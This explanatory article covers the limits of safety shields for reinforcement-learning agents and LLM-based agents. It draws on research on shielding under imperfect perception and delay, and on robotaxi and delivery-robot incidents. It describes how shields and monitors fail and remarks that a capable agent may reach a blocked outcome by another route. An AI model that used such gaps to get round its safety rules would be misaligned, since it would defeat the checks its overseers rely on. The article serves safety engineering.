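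The proof also depends on two steps that language models carry out. One model translates the manual into rules, and tests on example runs can reveal mistakes but cannot rule them out. Another, the labeler, converts the user's request and the tools' written results into facts that the shield can use. In one domain, an agent using Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 was the labeler. With five open-weight labelers not specially trained for labeling, this success rate fell to between 2% and 7%. With a small open-weight labeler trained on GPT-4.1's labels, it was 68%.

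Shields for these agents cannot guarantee maximal permissiveness with respect to real-world harm, because that requires a model of everything that might happen next. Without such a model, the engineer has to guess which commands are dangerous, and the rule will block some harmless commands and miss some harmful ones.

A model-based judge offers only an error rate measured on past cases, not a guarantee, and a newly discovered hazard may not resemble those cases. The safest design lets the judge send additional tool calls to a person but never overrule a block from a coded rule. The judge's mistakes can then cause delays but cannot weaken the rule that protects the database.

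## What a shield cannot catch

A formal shield can miss a hazard despite its proof, just as the coding agent's database rule can. The proof assumes that someone has written a rule for the hazard, that the sensors report the state correctly and on time, that the model includes everything that can happen, and that the system starts in a safe state.

### Hazards without a rule

Suppose builders open a second stairwell, Y, beside E on the delivery robot's detour, and nobody adds it to the map. The robot now falls into Y on 2% of its moves from E to F. The shield for rule 1, "never enter X", still allows this move, because in its model the move always leads to F.

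The proof that no run in the model reaches X is still correct, and the real robot never reaches X. But the backward computation starts from states that break the rule, and Y isn't in the model, so the shield doesn't block the robot from entering Y. Adding Y to the map wouldn't be enough, because the rule forbids only X. A rule against entering any stairwell would cover Y as soon as it was on the map.

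The shield also increases the robots' exposure to Y. Before the engineer blocked the corridor, no deliveries passed E. Now the detour takes every delivery past E, and at 100 deliveries a day, about two robots fall into Y daily. An operator who counted only falls into X would conclude that the shield had worked perfectly.

Waymo's robotaxis had a similar gap in April 2026, when an empty car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, the software recognised the hazard and slowed the car but let it continue into the water. It lacked an effective rule for stopping. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and in May the company was still working on a full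 remedy. A robotaxi's software does far more than a shield, but Waymo responded in the same way, by adding restrictions first and leaving repairs to the driving software for later.

A fix can also leave the hazard in place. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the US road safety regulator began examining whether a 2025 software update had stopped Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the update was fully deployed. Publicity may have increased reporting, so this is weak evidence that the update had no effect, but the update clearly didn't remove the hazard.

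An agent can also build a shield from its own mistakes, as in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022). Such a shield can stop the agent from repeating a mistake, but not from making it the first time.

### Sensors that misreport the state

On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light and collided with a bus. The bus driver had braked sharply, and up to nine passengers were injured. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* lists possible causes given by the robot's developer, Starship Technologies. Darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system, the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position, and its light sensor had not worked properly.

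A shield with the rule "never cross on red" would have allowed the crossing if it had received the same wrong reading. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a shield can keep a system out of any state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

Past success is limited evidence that the sensors are reliable. Starship told reporters that its robots had passed this junction more than 4,000 times, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte*. Even if the crossings were independent and equally risky, 4,000 successes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 1,300. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated the crash. That restriction works even when a robot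 misreads the signal.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis after some drove into closed freeway construction zones. The software could not recognise the closures, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). A rule against entering closed roads would therefore not have been triggered.

A shield can account for misreadings by checking each action against every state the robot might be in. Suppose the delivery robot's actions are "forward" and "back", and its camera can't distinguish A from D. Moving forward is safe at D, but from A it leads to B. Only moving back is safe in both places, so the shield makes the robot move back at both. If another rule forbade moving back at D, the shield would have to block both actions.

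*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal calibration to choose the set of possible states so that it includes the true state with a specified probability, such as 95%. The researchers tested the method in a simulation of an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. Higher confidence meant fewer failures, but the sets grew larger and the shield more often had no action to allow. The 95% probability also depends on the calibration images resembling those the system meets in use, and the shield itself changes which positions the system visits. The researchers leave a guarantee for the complete system to future work.

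### States that are only partly visible

A shield can be certain to prevent violations even if the sensors never reveal the full state, provided its model includes every transition that can really occur. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that lists every state that fits the observations and actions so far, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. But this shield treats a state with a probability of 0.01% like one with a probability of 49%, so it may block every action.

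Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, also use the probabilities. From labelled data, they estimate a range for how often the sensors give each reading in each state. These ranges determine a set $\mathcal B$ of beliefs, each of which gives every state $s$ a probability $b(s)$. The shield allows an action $a$ only if

$$\min_{b\in\mathcal B}\ \sum_{s:\,a\in\nabla(s)} b(s)\ \ge\ \beta$$

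The sum is the probability that a shield with perfect information, $\nabla$, would allow the action, and $\beta$ is the required level.

One of their numerical examples applies to the delivery robot. Suppose the robot is at either A or D, and the probability that it is at D is between 40% and 60%. The sensor then reports D, which it does 70–90% of the time at D and 20–40% of the time at A. By Bayes' rule, the probability of D is now between 54% and 87%. Moving forward is safe only at D, so a shield with $\beta=0.6$ blocks it, even though the robot is probably at D.

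If the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges, a run of $H$ steps stays safe with probability at least

$$(\beta\gamma)^H$$

where $\gamma$ is the lowest probability that an action $\nabla$ allows will keep the system in the safe region. Even with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0.95$, the guarantee over 20 steps is only 36%. To guarantee 95%, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.997.

Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on policies trained without one, as would be the case if a rule were added after training. In the taxiing task, the error rates came from a real vision system. In the grid task, 50 states produced only three readings. The table gives results from 200 runs per setting, with each shield tuned to minimize failures. A run counted as stuck if the shield blocked every action.

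| What the shield uses | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Grid: failed | Grid: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| List of possible states | Not given | Almost all | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| One estimate of the probabilities | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Range of probabilities | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

A shield with perfect knowledge of the state could have prevented every failure in these models, so the failures came from inaccurate perception. Using the range of probabilities instead of a single estimate reduced failures, but on the grid it also cut the share of runs that finished safely from 32% to 14%.

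The range method was too slow for two larger tasks, with 82 and 344 states. In the 82-state pole-balancing task, the sensor readings almost identified the state, and 97–99% of runs finished safely with every shield that could run. When engineers can improve the sensors, doing so may therefore help more than building a more elaborate shield.

### Late observations

If the delivery robot's position reaches the shield one step late, the shield can work out the current position from the moves it has already approved. It can't do this for a person or another vehicle, which may have moved in the meantime.

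*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to compute shields that remain safe wherever the other agent could have gone during the longest possible observation delay. The guarantee is still absolute as long as the real delay never exceeds this maximum and the rest of the model is correct.

Accounting for delays makes a shield more cautious and takes more computation. In one test, a simulated robot collected treasures while a child chased it. As the delay rose from zero to three steps, the robot's average score fell from 42.5 to 26.8, and the shield's interventions rose from 91 to 122 per 2,000 steps. In a driving simulator, computing a shield to protect pedestrians took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three half-second steps.

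### Harm from actions the shield allows

The injuries in Tallinn came from the braking, which threw standing passengers to the floor. If the bus had a shield whose model included vehicle positions and speeds but not standing passengers, the shield would treat braking as harmless and always brake as hard as necessary to avoid a collision.

Harm can also build up over a sequence of allowed actions, as the risk from repeated crossings does, even if the individual steps carry no risk. If the delivery robot leaves each parcel on the floor at G, one parcel is harmless but the twentieth may block a fire door. The twentieth delivery looks the same as the first in a model that records only the robot's position. An engineer who foresees the problem can add a parcel count to the state and forbid the twentieth delivery until someone clears the floor. A capable agent may also reach a blocked outcome by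 another route if the rules cover only the usual one.

Harm may come from the combined behaviour of several machines. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes robots that all rerouted at once as they left their station and blocked the pavement. A shield that models only one robot can't detect a crowd, because each robot's move is safe by itself. Modelling ten robots together, with nine positions each, would take $9^{10}$ states, or about 3.5 billion.

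### Harm from failing to act

During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK. A rule against collisions would not have prevented this, because a stationary car doesn't break it. A new rule that made every car stop at an unlit traffic light could cause the same gridlock, even if stopping were the safest choice for each car.

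A shield can prevent some failures to act by enforcing a deadline, such as "clear the junction within 30 seconds", but only if the system has an action that meets the deadline. If a delivery robot comes across an injured person and has no way of calling for help, no rule can make it call. Someone also has to foresee the duty to act, just as someone has to foresee a hazard such as a stairwell.

### Other agents outside the assumed limits

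A shield that protects against the worst case still depends on an assumed limit on what others can do. Cano Córdoba and colleagues assume that a pedestrian moves at most 1 metre in each half-second step, so with a delay of three steps their shield allows for 3 metres of unseen movement. Someone running at 4 metres per second would cover 6 metres in that time, and the safety proof would no longer apply. Doubling the assumed speed would cover the runner, but the car would have to brake earlier for people who are walking.

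*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that can't rule out a collision with other aircraft if they behave very irregularly. The paper suggests accepting a low risk in such cases, but the shield then needs realistic probabilities for this rare behaviour.

For the bus driver in Tallinn, the delivery robot was the agent that broke the assumed limits. If the bus had carried a shield designed on the assumption that nothing would cross on red, the shield would have let the bus approach at normal speed.

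### No safe action left

Infobae's *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús* (2026) reports that the bus driver braked immediately but was too close to avoid the robot. By then, a shield could have made the impact less severe but not prevented it. The delivery robot is in the same situation at B.

Some shields respond by allowing the safest remaining actions. Scarbro and colleagues point out that even the safest action may be entirely unsafe, so a shield that only compares actions with one another has no overall guarantee. They instead limit each action's risk to a fixed $\lambda$. If perception is perfect, the system starts safe and some action always passes, they prove that the chance of failure within $n$ steps is at most

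$$1-(1-\lambda)^n$$

The proof leaves out the difficult case, because it assumes that the system never runs out of allowed actions.

A system can reach a state where the shield allows no action, even without any unusual event. In the pedestrian simulation by Cano Córdoba and colleagues, rounding positions and speeds to whole steps occasionally caused this. The car never broke its safety rule in those tests, but the proof did not cover what it did once the shield had no allowed action.

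### What other safeguards add

Conservative models protect against inaccurate values. Cano Córdoba and colleagues deliberately underestimate the car's braking power, at 2 m/s², so their shield allows 25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. Robust shields, such as the one in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), protect against inaccurate probabilities in the same way. Neither approach covers an outcome that is missing from the model, such as the fall into Y. If an engineer modelled every position as a possible stairwell, the shield would block every move.

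Monitors for unfamiliar situations can react to a hazard that no rule covers. At the Tallinn junction, a monitor might have flagged the lighting, but probably not the location, because the robots had passed it thousands of times. Scarbro and colleagues suggest also treating it as a warning sign when the shield has no allowed actions left. A human operator can then take over, if the machine can safely wait for one.

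**Independent physical limits** work even when the map, the rule and the camera are all wrong. For example, a switch could lock the delivery robot's wheels when one drops over an edge. The switch would work at Y even if nobody knew Y existed, but at B the robot might still slide down the slope with its wheels locked.

A speed limit reduces the harm from collisions but doesn't prevent them. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* reports that two companies' robots broke glass panels in bus shelters within days of each other, without injuring anyone. One of the companies, Coco Robotics, said its robots travel at no more than about 5 miles per hour and had never before hit such a structure in over a million miles.

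The independence of the safeguards matters as much as the limit. If a shield and a switch each fail once in a thousand dangerous situations, and their failures are unrelated, they fail together once in a million. Two safeguards that rely on the same camera may both fail in the dark.

**Human review** can find missing rules, but often only after an incident. Fox Business reports that regulators date the first flooding incident to 20 April. But WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) cites a local newspaper report that another empty Waymo got stuck in high water in San Antonio on 4 April. If the two incidents had the same cause, a review of the earlier one could have led to the restrictions 16 days sooner. The capture-the-flag study found that reviewers also miss faults in rules they read, so they need incident records as well as formulas.

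The delivery robot's wheel switch could supply such records. If the switch stops a robot at the edge of Y and reports the position, staff can cover the stairwell, and an engineer can add it to the map before another robot gets there.
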